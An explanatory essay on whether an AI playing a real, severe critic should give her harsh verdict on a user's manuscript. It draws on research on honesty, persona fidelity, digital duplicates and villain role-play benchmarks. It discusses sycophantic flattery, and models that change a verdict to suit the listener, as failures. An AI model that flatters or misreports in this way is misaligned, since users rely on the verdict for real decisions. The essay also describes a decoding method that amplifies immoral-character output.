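# Should an AI impersonating a real expert give that expert's unflattering verdict?

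## What it means for an AI to judge work in a real person's name

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write in the manner of a particular person. People use this ability to get criticism, pasting in an essay, a business plan or a song and asking what a certain editor, investor or producer would think of it. The model then plays a named persona, a character with the name of a real person, living or dead. If that person is known for harsh judgments, the model can reproduce the harshness or soften it for the user's sake, and it is not obvious how far it should do either.

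An invented case makes the choice concrete. A first-time novelist gives a chatbot the opening chapter of a manuscript and asks for a review as Doreen Pask would write it. Pask, also invented, is alive, reviews fiction for a newspaper and has a reputation for severity. In the chapter a woman clears out her late mother's house. Ten of its eleven pages are memories, and when her brother turns up on the last page the two of them explain their feelings to each other. Suppose that Pask, if she ever read it, would think it a failure. The model could write a harsh reply, a tactful one or a flattering one:

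- Harsh: "Ten pages of furniture and then two people read their diaries aloud. This is not a chapter, it is the notes for one. Bin it and start when the brother knocks."
- Tactful: "You know this family well, and it shows. But the chapter doesn't work yet. The story starts when the brother arrives, and the dialogue explains what readers should be left to notice. I would set these pages aside and begin again from the knock at the door."
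- Flattering: "An assured debut with a real feel for family life. It takes its time, and you might trim a line or two of dialogue, but I would gladly read on."

### Verdict and delivery

The harsh and tactful replies give the same verdict on the work: the chapter fails, for the same two reasons, and the novelist should start again. They differ in delivery, meaning tone and wording. The flattering reply changes the verdict, so a novelist who believes it sends the chapter to agents instead of rewriting it.

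Sharp wording does not guarantee a severe verdict, either. A model could write "I threw three books across the room this month and this wasn't one of them; trim the brother and carry on." That sounds like Pask, but the novelist would conclude that the chapter is nearly finished.

Cognitive scientists have a formal account of how speakers trade honesty against kindness, and Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, applied it to chatbots. In their scenarios someone has baked a cake or written a poem and asks another person for an opinion. The researchers fix that person's real opinion in advance, as a number of stars from one to five, and the model picks a remark from eight options. The account gives each possible remark a total value:

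$$U_{\text{total}} = \omega_{\text{inf}}\,U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}\,U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}}\,U_{\text{pre}}$$

The informational term $U_{\text{inf}}$ is the logarithm of the probability that a listener assigns to the true number of stars after hearing the remark. The social term $U_{\text{soc}}$ is the average number of stars the listener would infer, so praise scores high regardless of the true number. The presentational term $U_{\text{pre}}$ is higher for remarks that show the listener the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project. The weights $\omega$ represent how much the speaker cares about each term, and the speaker favours remarks with a high weighted total.

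Here the stars are the verdict and the remark is the delivery. The informational term shows where the delivery starts to make the verdict unclear. In the experiment behind this account, which Yoon and colleagues ran with human participants and published in 2020, speakers who wanted to be both kind and informative would call a very bad cake "not amazing". A listener might take that to mean two or three stars. Gentle wording preserves a verdict only if the listener can still work it out, so the tactful reply has to include the words "doesn't work".

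Models do not always do this. Zhao and Hawkins (2025) ran a similar test on models of the GPT-4o generation in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*. Overall, the larger models made much the same choices as people. But when told to be purely informative about a poor performance, people often said it "was bad", while the models sometimes kept to softer language.

In both experiments the researchers told the model the true rating. Nobody tells it what Pask thinks of the chapter. It has to estimate her verdict before it can word it, and a reply can come out too kind at either step. (Leniency, the average amount by which a simulated person rates work higher than the real one does, is a measure of the verdict and leaves delivery aside.)

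### Three questions in one request

"Review this as Pask would" runs together three questions. What would Pask say? What is true of the chapter? What would help the novelist?

Sending Pask the chapter could settle what she would say about it, but not whether she was right. She may have no patience with family stories, and good critics often disagree about good books. Some points are plain fact, such as the brother arriving on the last page, and a few experienced editors would probably agree on a good deal more. What would help depends on the novelist. Someone about to pay for a print run needs to hear that the chapter fails, while someone who began writing last month may get more out of a single fault to fix.

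Pask's opinion of a chapter can differ from a fair assessment of it. If Pask would hate a good chapter, a faithful imitation misleads the novelist about the work, and a fair assessment under Pask's name misrepresents her. The tactful reply keeps Pask's judgment but softens how she talks, so that the novelist can use it more easily. The flattering reply is wrong about Pask's opinion and, if she is right, about the chapter too, so the only argument for it is that encouragement might do some good. But the novelist will read the praise as Pask's, even though Pask never gave it. Because Pask rarely praises anything, it will carry more weight than the same praise from a chatbot.

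### How a model produces a named persona

In pre-training, the first of two training stages, a developer trains the AI to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of documents. Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that predicting well requires a model of whoever is writing or speaking, so continuing a speech by Barack Obama requires some model of Obama. Pask's reviews, interviews with her and other people's complaints about her would likewise give the AI a model of Pask. If there are more complaints than reviews, it may learn more about her reputation than about how she judges work.

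In post-training, the developer then adjusts the predictor to answer as one character, a helpful, knowledgeable and well-meaning one that Marks and colleagues call the Assistant. Much of this work is preference training, which adjusts the model towards answers that people, or a second model that predicts people's choices, rate more highly. The obvious risk is sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy. The flattering reply would be sycophantic, but the tactful one would not, because the novelist still learns that the chapter fails.

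The model adopts the persona at the user's request. For a famous critic, the name may be enough. For a less famous one, the user or a company can add material to the prompt, such as a profile or old reviews retrieved from her archive. *Learning to Simulate Individuals from Macro Social Signals* (2026) includes a prompt that supplies a profile of one member of a discussion site, an article and the comment thread so far, then asks for the comment that person would post next, "in their own voice, wording and length". The prompt also forbids any mention of being a model. These instructions cover delivery, but the model has to infer from the profile what the person would think of the article. *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that instructions about style are not enough for good role-play, because characters tend not to stay consistent when a conversation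 runs long or the scene changes.

The model then writes the review a few characters at a time, each choice depending on everything before it. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares it to an improvising actor rather than one following a script. On this view, the model starts with a range of possible versions of Pask and narrows that range as it writes. The same request can therefore produce different verdicts on different runs, and a review that happens to open with a compliment is probably more likely to end with one.

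The Assistant is still there while it plays Pask. Marks and colleagues distinguish faithful actors, who set their own goals aside while in character, from unfaithful ones, who change the part to serve those goals, like an actor who has Hamlet argue for higher actors' pay. They are describing some other character playing the Assistant, but the distinction also applies to the Assistant playing a critic. If its training has rewarded encouragement, its version of Pask may be too encouraging. *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* (2025) gives a reason to expect this. GPT-4o and most of the other tuned models in its tests were worse at staying in character when the persona was socially undesirable, such as careless or close-minded, and the paper suggests that alignment training may have steered them towards likeable traits.

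### What counts as a faithful Pask

Persona fidelity is how closely a model's output matches what the person would say, in style, views or verdicts. A model can succeed at one of these and fail at another, and most research concentrates on manner. In *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) define persona fidelity by the target's "psychological and stylistic characteristics" and separate it from knowing facts about the person. A model may know Pask's whole career and still write like somebody else. Their method scores how a reply frames the task, its stance towards the other person, and its linguistic style. The lenient review of the chapter could score well on all three.

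Li and colleagues also found that language models are unreliable judges of fidelity. On a strict accuracy measure, GPT-5.4 scored 97% when the mismatched personality was the exact opposite of the right one, but about 45% when the two were similar. Earlier work they cite found that such judges are too generous to replies that are polite and fluent but out of character, which is a problem when the character is a severe critic.

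Imitating an expert's style is hard for an AI, even without imitating her judgment. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested how well six models, including GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could imitate 100 Amazon reviewers from samples of their writing. An imitation succeeded if its stylistic distance from the sample fell below the threshold that best separates pairs of texts by the same person from pairs by different people. Most of the models struggled. Gemini 3 Pro appeared to do best, but it had copied sentences and phrases from the samples far more than human authors repeat themselves. An imitation of Pask built from her old sentences would sound like her but say little about this chapter.

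Readers can't reliably tell from how an answer sounds whether the real person would have given it. *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) describes an experiment in which the philosopher Daniel Dennett answered ten philosophical questions, and GPT-3, an early language model, produced four answers to each in his manner. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work picked out his answer 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. An imitation can be that convincing without correctly predicting what the person would say.

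### Published views and extrapolated ones

Pask has never seen the novelist's manuscript, so any verdict on it in her name is an extrapolation from what she wrote about other books. If the novelist had asked about a famous novel Pask reviewed in 2019, the model could have reported her published view, which anyone could look up. How well models extrapolate is much less certain than how well they recall.

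Gulaya (2026), in *Beyond Recall*, tested this on 14 public-domain autobiographies. Each author's habits of judgment were described in a profile of about 5,000 words, based on half of the book. A model then predicted how the author would respond to situations from the other half, and a panel of five language models scored each prediction against what the author wrote. The profiles improved the predictions on average, most for people the model had learned little about in pre-training. Gulaya works for a company that builds such profiles, and no humans scored the predictions, so the result needs repeating elsewhere.

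In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a harder test and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They collected papers by 217 AI researchers, gave models each person's earlier work and asked how that person would approach a problem in a field they took up later. Three senior doctoral students read a sample of 100 outputs per model. They judged that GPT-5.1 had carried over the researcher's way of thinking in 2% of cases, and a large version of Qwen-3 in none. More than half of the outputs only imitated the earlier work. The students agreed with one another only moderately, and stronger models have appeared since. Still, an AI critic could easily fail in the same way, complaining about adverbs because Pask once did when the chapter's real problem is that nothing happens in it.

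### Whose name, and who is asking

Pask is alive, so she could read the chapter, show that the imitation was wrong, and object to it. A dead critic leaves only writings, which contain no verdict on a new manuscript. Dennett could supply his own answers to the ten questions, but he died in 2024, so nobody can now supply his answer to another one.

Some people build the persona themselves. The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026) describes several clones made with the person's consent. Jeremy Allaire, who runs the stablecoin company Circle, made one from podcast interviews, public writing and internal messages and opened it to more than 1,000 employees. At Harvard Business School, students practise their pitches on video doubles of their professors. Such clones can still challenge people. When a reporter told the double of the podcast host Lenny Rachitsky that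 an imaginary peanut-brittle company would sell to children, it argued that the real customers were the children's parents. The owner of a clone can decide how severe it should be and answer for that decision, but Pask has made no such decision.

It also matters whether the persona comes from a user's private request or from a product sold under the expert's name. In March 2026 the technology journalist Casey Newton, in *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will*, objected to Grammarly's Expert Review, a paid feature that offered advice under the names of writers, including Newton, without asking them. Newton conceded that any chatbot will edit a draft "the way Casey Newton would" without asking permission either. Newton still thought the product was worse, because the company had chosen a list of real people and charged a subscription for advice in their names, but called the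 distinction "narrower than I'd like it to be". The novelist's request is private, and its one reader typed Pask's name and knows that she had no part in the reply, whereas a customer who buys a "Pask review" from a company may not know that.

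## The arguments for giving, softening or withholding the harsh verdict

A model that receives the novelist's request could give Pask's probable verdict at full strength, soften it, or decline to speak as Pask. Philosophers have written a lot about imitating real people and about whether chatbots can lie, but much less about harsh critics, so the arguments here often rely on other cases, such as a friend's music or a bluff at poker.

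### Giving the harsh verdict

The simplest argument for the harsh verdict treats the request as a question about a person:

1. "Review this as Pask would" asks what Pask would say about the chapter.
2. The right answer depends on Pask, however kind or cruel it turns out to be.
3. Pask would probably call the chapter a failure.
4. A reply in which she likes it is therefore a false report about her.

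A loan applicant might ask a friend who once worked for the bank manager how the manager will react to the application. If the friend says "he'll love it" just to calm the applicant's nerves, the friend hasn't answered the question.

Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, offer an explanation of what is wrong with such an answer. They hold that an act is honest towards someone to the extent that it gives that person good reason to trust the speaker to cooperate in whatever they are doing together. In conversation, they equate this with the philosopher Paul Grice's Cooperative Principle, under which speakers should contribute what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires. If the purpose is to learn what Pask would think, the flattering reply works against it. The tactful reply serves it fairly well, because it misrepresents only how she talks. A line such as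 "Pask would put this more brutally" corrects that.

But the novelist may have named Pask for some other reason, such as wanting high standards, a laugh, or a change from the chatbot's usual cheerfulness. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues themselves argue that the social role of AI systems is underspecified, which leaves it unclear what honesty requires of them. This weakens the argument less than it seems to, because a novelist who wants encouragement can get it from the chatbot in its own voice. Encouragement presented as Pask's opinion is a false report about Pask, whatever the novelist was hoping for.

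Praise in a severe critic's name also carries authority that the model has not earned. Suppose that one opening chapter in ten is ready for agents, and that the real Pask would praise 30% of the ready ones and 1% of the rest. By Bayes' rule, her praise would raise the probability that a chapter is ready from 10% to

$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.10}{0.30 \times 0.10 + 0.01 \times 0.90} \approx 77\%.$$

Suppose that an imitation praises 90% of the ready chapters and 60% of the others. Its praise raises the probability that a chapter is ready to only 14%. These figures are invented, but a novelist who mistook the imitation's praise for Pask's would similarly overestimate the chance that a chapter is ready.

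Newton had a similar complaint about Grammarly's Expert Review, in which an imitation of the investigative reporter John Carreyrou suggested opening an article with sensory imagery. Newton asked why Grammarly would "launder such anodyne advice through the stolen persona" of such a writer, and answered that Carreyrou has an authority Grammarly lacks. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025), which discusses simulations of the dead, warns that users can start to treat a program's predictions as if they had the actual person's authority.

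One reply is that the novelist knows Pask did not write the review and could discount it. But a single review doesn't show how generous the imitation is, so the novelist wouldn't know how much to discount. A better reply is that the argument applies equally to blame. An imitation that condemned nearly every chapter would be just as uninformative, and Pask's name might persuade the novelist to throw out a good one. The argument therefore supports imitating Pask accurately, which means being harsh about this chapter but perhaps not about the next.

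Another argument for the harsh verdict is that adults may decide for themselves what criticism to hear. The novelist chose a critic known for severity, and a model that secretly substitutes a gentler one overrides that choice. But the model can't see who is typing. The user could be fifteen or in distress, and someone who asks for severity may not have expected this much. Those are reasons to check first or to soften the verdict openly. They don't justify softening it secretly, because the novelist then wouldn't know there was a harsher version to ask for. The novelist also can't consent on behalf of Pask, who hasn't agreed to be portrayed as rude to anyone.

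### Softening it

Much of the case for softening concerns wording:

1. What helps the novelist in a review by Pask is her standards and how they apply to the chapter.
2. The jokes about furniture and diaries add hurt to those standards and nothing else.
3. So the model can drop the jokes without losing anything the novelist needs.

The tactful reply settles this almost completely by changing only the delivery, but it may not convey how bad the chapter is. "I would set these pages aside" is less definite than "Bin it", and the "yet" in "doesn't work yet" suggests a hope that Pask may not share. The model can fix this by adding a plain sentence such as "I would not show this to an agent." A user who wanted Pask for her funny insults does lose something, but can ask for them.

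Real teachers also adjust to their pupils. If Pask would speak gently to a beginner, a faithful impersonation has to do the same. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a research programme for personality clones, supports this view of fidelity, holding that the best clone diverges from the original in the way the original would itself have changed. A clone that repeated Pask's old harsh judgements to everyone would fail that test.

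However, this argument justifies only as much softening as Pask would have allowed, and the model may have no record of how she treated beginners. The model's trained habit of encouragement could easily be mistaken for her tact.

Teachers adjust what they mention as well as how they say it. They may raise one fault and leave the others for next week, which falls somewhere between changing the delivery and changing the verdict. Whether this is honest depends on what the pupil wanted to know. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues give the example of a therapist who withholds personal opinions but is still a cooperative partner in the conversation, because its purpose is to help the patient understand their own patterns of thought. A writing lesson can work the same way. If the novelist asks what to practise next, the model could have Pask discuss the dialogue and leave out her opinion of the whole chapter.

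Their other example is St Athanasius, whose persecutors met him on a river and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. "Not far away," he replied, and rowed past them. He said nothing false, but he misled them by leaving out what they needed to know. Suppose the novelist asks whether the chapter is ready for agents, and the model has Pask answer: "You know this family well, and I want to find out what the brother is after." Pask might agree with every word, but the novelist would still be misled and send the chapter off.

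Another argument for softening is that a critic's reputation comes from her public work. Pask reviews for newspaper readers, who want to know whether to buy a book and may enjoy seeing a bad one taken apart. She might be kinder when advising a writer in private, in which case a model that learned about her from her reviews would make her too harsh. She might equally be blunter, with no readers or lawyers to think of. Newton describes the suggestions that his friend Kara Swisher, the technology journalist, gives in private as "blunt, clear-eyed, and hilarious", quite unlike the ones Grammarly produced under her name, but one friendship isn't evidence about Pask. The difference between public and private criticism makes any prediction of her verdict less certain, but it is no reason to shift the prediction towards praise.

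None of this defends the flattering reply, which needs the stronger premise that kindness can justify a false verdict. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues accept that a kind falsehood can sometimes be permissible, all things considered, although it remains dishonest. But one of their examples shows how little this supports the flattering reply. Above all, Suze wants her friend Jeremy to be happy. He shows her a piece of music he has composed and asks whether it is any good, because he has to decide whether to show it to a producer. She notices only its good points and sincerely concludes that it is great.

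If Suze tells Jeremy so, she isn't lying, but she knows she tends to flatter people and often can't tell when she is doing it. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues add a maxim of Consideration to Grice's list: do not say something if you have reason to believe that your listener would not rely on it, given their stakes and your evidence. Jeremy has a producer waiting, so he would not want to rely on Suze. If he were only curious about her taste in music, she could honestly say the same thing.

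Preference training may have given the model the same bias as Suze, and neither the model nor the novelist can reliably tell when that bias is affecting the verdict. Kindness might excuse flattering someone who writes for pleasure and will show the chapter to nobody, but hardly someone about to send it to agents, who may not agree to read a second version.

### Leaving Pask's name out

A different objection applies to all three replies, the tactful one included:

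1. Pask has not read the chapter, so any verdict on it in her name is a guess.
2. Models often guess wrongly about individuals.
3. When the guess is wrong, other people may blame or credit Pask for it.
4. She has not agreed to take that risk.
5. So the model should not give verdicts in her name.

There is good evidence that models wrongly guess what people would say. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, compared people with simulations of them in 19 preregistered studies and found only a weak correlation between their answers. Several groups that build simulated people also worry about attaching real names to them. *MatrAIx* (2026), a project that released a million simulated personas, does not approve of using them to impersonate a named individual or to attribute opinions to a real person. *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social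 Networks* (2025), whose models learned from real users' posts, warns that convincing fabrications could damage those users' reputations. *Who are you?* (2026) calls impersonators built without permission an even more pressing concern than digital twins built with consent.

In the novelist's case, either reply could do harm. If the novelist posts the harsh one online, some people will conclude that Pask jeered at a beginner's story about a dead mother's house. The flattering one could do more harm, because "An assured debut", attributed to Pask in a letter to an agent, is a forged endorsement. The agent might not notice the forgery. *Creating a large language model of a philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2024) reports that ordinary participants were close to chance at telling GPT-3's answers from Daniel Dennett's.

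Softening the verdict does not help, because a tactful reply still attributes to Pask words she never said, and its warmth might embarrass her more than a good insult would.

The obvious reply to this argument is that people guess at each other's opinions all the time. A friend who wasn't certain could still tell the novelist "Pask would hate this" without wronging anybody. But the friend, unlike a model speaking as Pask, is openly guessing. The model could do the same by writing "Pask would probably dislike this, since she has often complained about slow openings", if she has. The argument is therefore a strong objection to first-person verdicts that aren't marked as guesses, but only a weak one to predictions.

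It also counts more heavily in public than in private. *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging each simulation as a tool for a particular context, by its likely harm and whether that harm is proportionate. It adds four supporting values (information permission, transparency, authenticity and appropriate access), whose weight varies by domain. By that approach, a guess marked as such that only the novelist reads would probably be acceptable. A subscription service that sells Pask's verdicts without asking her would be much harder to justify. Julia Angwin, another writer whose name appeared in Expert Review, has brought legal claims on similar grounds.

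### Her criteria without her voice

As a compromise, the model could apply Pask's published standards while speaking as itself. Its reply to the novelist might read: "Pask's reviews often object to openings that delay the story and to characters who explain their feelings. This chapter fails by those standards. The brother arrives on the last page, and then he and his sister explain everything. I would start again from the knock at the door."

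This answers several of the objections. The novelist can look up the reviews and check the page where the brother arrives. Nobody could mistake the reply for a quotation from Pask. It is severe about the chapter without being rude, and an adult who wants severe standards still gets them.

The main weakness is that a critic's criteria don't determine her verdict. Pask may have praised a novel that opens with forty pages describing furniture because its sentences were so good. A critic is worth consulting largely for how she weighs one thing against another, and a list of her complaints leaves that out. A model that applied the list strictly might condemn a chapter that Pask would have liked. It could also attribute to her a rule that belongs to another critic or to nobody. The compromise is also no use to someone who wants to rehearse for a meeting with her, because a rehearsal needs somebody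 to play Pask.

It also isn't obvious that this avoids using her name. Downes (2026) writes about education and technology and commented on Expert Review. Downes thought that "editing in the style of Jay Rosen", the press critic, seemed different from painting in the style of Picasso, but found the difference hard to pin down. Downes then asked about physics lectures in the style of Richard Feynman.

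One possible answer is that an edit judges somebody's work. An edit under Rosen's name attributes to him an opinion about a particular article, while a pastiche of Picasso attributes no opinion to Picasso. An imitation Feynman lecture makes claims about physics, which a student can check without knowing what Feynman thought. Applying Pask's criteria in the model's own voice is more like the lecture, because the claims are about the chapter, but only if it is clear that the model is making them. Grammarly described the Carreyrou suggestion as "inspired by" his book *Bad Blood*, which is a criterion of a sort, but it presented the advice under his name, and Newton still objected.

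### Asserting and performing

A defender of the flattering reply can still argue that it was only role-play. Just as an actor who confesses to a murder on stage has not actually confessed, a model that praises a chapter while playing Pask has perhaps not praised it.

The plea depends on the difference between asserting and performing. To assert something is to put it forward as true and answer for it. According to *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024), listeners usually expect someone who asserts a claim to defend it against reasonable challenges, give reasons for it, not contradict it a moment later, and withdraw it if it proves unsupported. An audience expects none of this from an actor. Some AI developers similarly distinguish, in their published rules, between a model's sincere statements and the parts it plays.

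One act can be both an assertion and a performance. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues explain that a poker bluff breaks the norms of assertion if we treat it as a statement about the cards, but is honest as a move in the game, because the players have all agreed to a game that includes bluffing. Stacking the deck is dishonest even as a move. When the model has Pask claim that she threw three books across the room this month, the claim is like a bluff, because the novelist knows that nobody threw any books. If the novelist is trying to find out how Pask would judge the chapter, changing her verdict is more like stacking the deck.

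A more radical version of the plea is that a model never asserts anything. According to *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, a chatbot is always role-playing, even as a helpful assistant, so it has no beliefs of its own and cannot literally lie. But the paper adds that if a chatbot tricks someone into sending real money to a real bank account, it is no consolation that the chatbot was only playing a part.

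The paper also describes how to tell kinds of false statement apart by a model's behaviour, without deciding whether the model believes anything. If the model is making things up, its answers to the same prompt will vary widely between runs. If it is playing a truthful character but has the wrong information, its answers will be consistent but false. If it is playing a deceiver, its answers will change with the listener, like those of a car dealer who lies to each buyer only about what that buyer doesn't know.

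The novelist can test this by asking for the verdict several times. If ten runs range from "bin it" to "an assured debut", they give no usable prediction of Pask's verdict. Ten that agree could still be wrong about her, and because post-training tends to make a model's answers more alike, agreement is weaker evidence than it was for the untuned models the paper discusses. The most informative test is to tell the model that a rival wrote the chapter. If the simulated Pask then condemns what she had admired, the model is fitting the verdict to the listener. The real Pask might well change her delivery with the author in the room, but a good critic would not change her verdict.

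The decision depends on which parts of the review the novelist takes seriously. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that people who talk to chatbots are usually playing a game of make-believe, and borrows the philosopher Kendall Walton's distinction between two ways of playing. Sometimes people play for the sake of the game, as when children pretend that the carpet is lava. At other times they use make-believe to learn about the world. Imagining Italy as a boot, for example, helps you find the town of Crotone, which is on the arch. In the second case, players take a claim out of the game and use it in real life, which Mallory calls exporting. Someone who reports that "Siri says the film is on at 8pm" need not think that Siri literally says anything, but will still go to the cinema at that time.

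A novelist who laughs at the line about the diaries and closes the window takes nothing in the harsh reply as true, but one who is deciding whether to submit the manuscript takes at least four claims from it: the story starts too late, the dialogue explains too much, Pask would reject the chapter, and it is not ready. Both treat the furniture, the diaries and the bin as part of the performance. The performance therefore excuses Pask's manner and any invented anecdotes about her week, but not a false verdict, because the novelist relies on the verdict as if it were an assertion. That can happen even when the novelist knows who is speaking. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) points out that users can treat a chatbot's output as a set of assertions, and come to believe it, without consciously pretending anything.

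Williams and Bayne reject Mallory's theory because it makes a chatbot different from a pocket calculator only in being a more convincing prop. They prefer to call chatbots "proto-asserters", which have some of the abilities that assertion requires, as toddlers do. The novelist has the same problem on either view, and would have it even if the model were only a tool. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues hold that honesty applies only to things it makes sense to trust as persons, and that we merely rely on an alarm clock. If the model is like the clock, the flattering reply is not dishonest, but it is still inaccurate, so the novelist still sends out the wrong chapter.

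That leaves the question of who is responsible for the verdict. Williams and Bayne, following the philosophers Butlin and Viebahn, describe two kinds of proxy. A spokesperson who reads out a prepared statement only passes on someone else's assertion. One who is free to improvise makes claims about what the employer believes, and is at fault if those claims are unwarranted. A model playing Pask resembles the improviser because it has no statement from her about this chapter, but Pask never hired it. The responsibility therefore seems to fall on the company that runs the model, and also on the novelist if they pass the reply on as Pask's.

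### When Pask is wrong

The arguments so far rest on the assumption that Pask would be right about the chapter. If the chapter is good and she would hate it anyway, wording her verdict better can't help. The tactful reply persuades the novelist to throw away ten sound pages, and a novelist who believed the flattering reply might send Pask the book.

The model can resolve this by giving both opinions separately: "Pask would call this slow and tell you to cut to the brother. I think the slowness works, and an agent who likes family novels may well agree." This means dropping the character for a sentence or two, but a novelist deciding whether to send the book to agents or write another draft probably cares more about the answer than the illusion. The two opinions aren't independent, though, because one model produced both. If "Pask" and the model agree that the chapter is ready, they may share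 a mistake.

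## Laboratory tests of whether models can play severe characters

To give Pask's verdict, whether harshly or tactfully, a model must be able to hold a severe opinion while in character. The closest laboratory tests of that ability have models play fictional villains, disagreeable personas and essay markers told to be strict. The villain tests are the most detailed, although villains resemble Pask the least.

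### Heroes, egoists and villains

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models play bad people as well as good ones in *Too Good to be Bad*. They took characters and scenes from books. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sorted the characters into four moral levels and gave each character several traits from a list of 77. The finished test, Moral RolePlay, has 800 characters, 200 at each level.

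The prompt opens with "You are an expert actor, and you will now portray the character", gives the name, and requires the model to write everything in that character's persona and tone. It then provides a profile and a scene, which the model continues. In one scene, King Joffrey from *Game of Thrones* rides through a starving crowd that hates him. The traits listed in his profile include cruelty, arrogance and sarcasm.

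A language model then reads the result and deducts between 1 and 5 points for each thing that doesn't fit the character. The score is

$$S = 5 - 0.5\,D - 0.1\,D_m + 0.15\,T$$

where $D$ is the total of the deductions, $D_m$ is the largest single deduction and $T$ is the number of times the character speaks. The last term compensates for longer dialogues, which offer more chances to slip.

In one scene Maeve, a manipulative fairy queen, tries to talk her way into a suspicious king's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 lost 5 points for having her give away the location of a key and 3 for having her snarl with rage. If she spoke four times (an invented figure), the model's score would be $5 - 4 - 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1$. GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, kept her smiling and calculating and lost 4 points for one reckless provocation. With the same number of turns, it would score 3.2.

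Averaged over all the models, the scores fell as the characters got worse:

| Level | Kind of character | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| 2 | Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| 3 | Egoists | 2.71 |
| 4 | Villains | 2.62 |

Most of the fall in scores comes between the flawed-but-good characters and the egoists. Selfishness seems to be the main obstacle, with outright malice adding little. The whole fall, from 3.21 to 2.62, is also smaller than the paper's title suggests. Under the formula, deducting one more point lowers a score by 0.5 or 0.6, so the average villain lost about one point more than the average paragon. For comparison, a single bad lapse loses five points.

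The pattern held under two changes to the set-up. Results were almost the same whether the prompt told the model that it was the character or that it was playing the character. Letting models reason before they answered didn't help either. The average for villains was 2.59 without reasoning and 2.57 with it.

Yi and colleagues blame safety training for models' poor performance as villains. They point out that the Claude models, which have a reputation for strong safety training, ranked much lower at playing villains than in a popular ranking of chatbots by users' votes. Claude Opus 4.1 came second in the popular ranking but sixteenth of eighteen at playing villains, while GLM-4.6 came tenth in the popular ranking and first at playing villains. These results are suggestive, but the models differ in many ways besides safety training.

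### Where a harsh critic would fall

Pask is severe on behalf of readers who might otherwise waste their money, so she isn't a villain and would probably count as flawed but good. Models scored 3.14 for playing such characters, almost as high as for paragons.

Yi and colleagues averaged the penalties of the characters who had each trait. Negative traits had the highest average, at 3.41, compared with 3.23 for neutral traits and 3.16 for positive ones. But the traits with the highest penalties among villains were hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness, none of which describes a critic who says exactly what she thinks.

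Of the ten most common traits, "arrogant" probably comes closest to describing a harsh critic. Among flawed-but-good characters, the penalty was 3.02 for arrogant ones and 3.31 for kind ones, so models played the arrogant ones slightly better, although there were only 32 of them. Sarcasm doesn't seem to be much of an obstacle either. Two of the five villains with the lowest penalties were sarcastic, including the one with the lowest, a cruel and arrogant gentleman from *Les Misérables*, while none of the five with the highest penalties was.

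These figures need some caution because each trait's penalty is based on characters who have several other traits too. "Loyal" had a higher penalty than "cruel" at both levels where the two can be compared, even though safety training is unlikely to make models bad at portraying loyalty.

When models failed at subtle villains, they often made them too aggressive, which is a more worrying finding for anyone who wants a good imitation of Pask. Claude's version of the scene at the tower became a shouting match in which Maeve called the king an "arrogant fool". A model with the same habit could reproduce Pask's rudeness but get her judgment wrong, keeping the joke about the furniture and leaving out her observation that the story starts when the brother arrives.

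The test has other limits. The characters come from books, so the model is continuing a story, and no user has asked for a verdict on their work or might be hurt by one. A model also did the scoring, so the scores reflect its biases. Li and colleagues warn that such judges are too generous to polite, fluent replies. If this holds for villains, the real fall in quality is larger than 0.59.

### Why models play bad people badly

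Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, ran a more controlled experiment. They used one template to write profiles of 211 characters, about half of them moral and half immoral, and gave the profiles to five open models. With a detailed profile, the models played famous and newly invented characters about equally well. This is mildly encouraging for imitations of less famous critics, as long as someone supplies the material.

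The characters' morality mattered much more, and all five models did worse with immoral characters, both in interviews and in longer scenes. To check that nothing else about the characters was responsible, Jun and colleagues rewrote moral profiles as immoral ones without changing the personal details, and scores fell sharply. Reversing only the character's motives, or only their morals or goals, produced about half the effect.

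Scores fell most when the immoral part of a character's profile was their motives, particularly their goals and moral views. Scores held up fairly well when the immoral part was the character's personality, which covers traits such as agreeableness and extraversion. A blunt book critic has a disagreeable personality but respectable motives, because she wants better books. On this evidence, models should be able to play her, or at least sound like her.

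Jun and colleagues also compared two versions of one model, OLMo 3.1 32B, from before and after preference training. Its fidelity score for moral characters rose slightly, from 15.9 to 16.7, while its score for immoral ones fell from 13.4 to 7.0. This is better evidence than a comparison between companies, because the two versions differ only in that stage of training. (Why training on people's preferences also produces flattery is a separate matter.)

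The ability to play immoral characters doesn't disappear, though. At each step of writing, a model gives every possible next word or part of a word a score, called a logit. Jun and colleagues ran the model twice, once with the full profile and once with the immoral parts removed, and combined the results:

$$\tilde{z} = z_{\text{full}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{full}} - z_{\text{cleaned}})$$

The bracketed term is the contribution of the immoral parts of the profile, and setting $\alpha = 1$ counts it twice. On Qwen3-8B, a small model, this raised the fidelity score for immoral characters from 6.4 to 14.4 without any new training, so the model already had an ability that its usual output didn't show. A similar method might bring out suppressed harshness when a model plays a critic, but it would exaggerate whatever the profile contains, including any mistakes about her.

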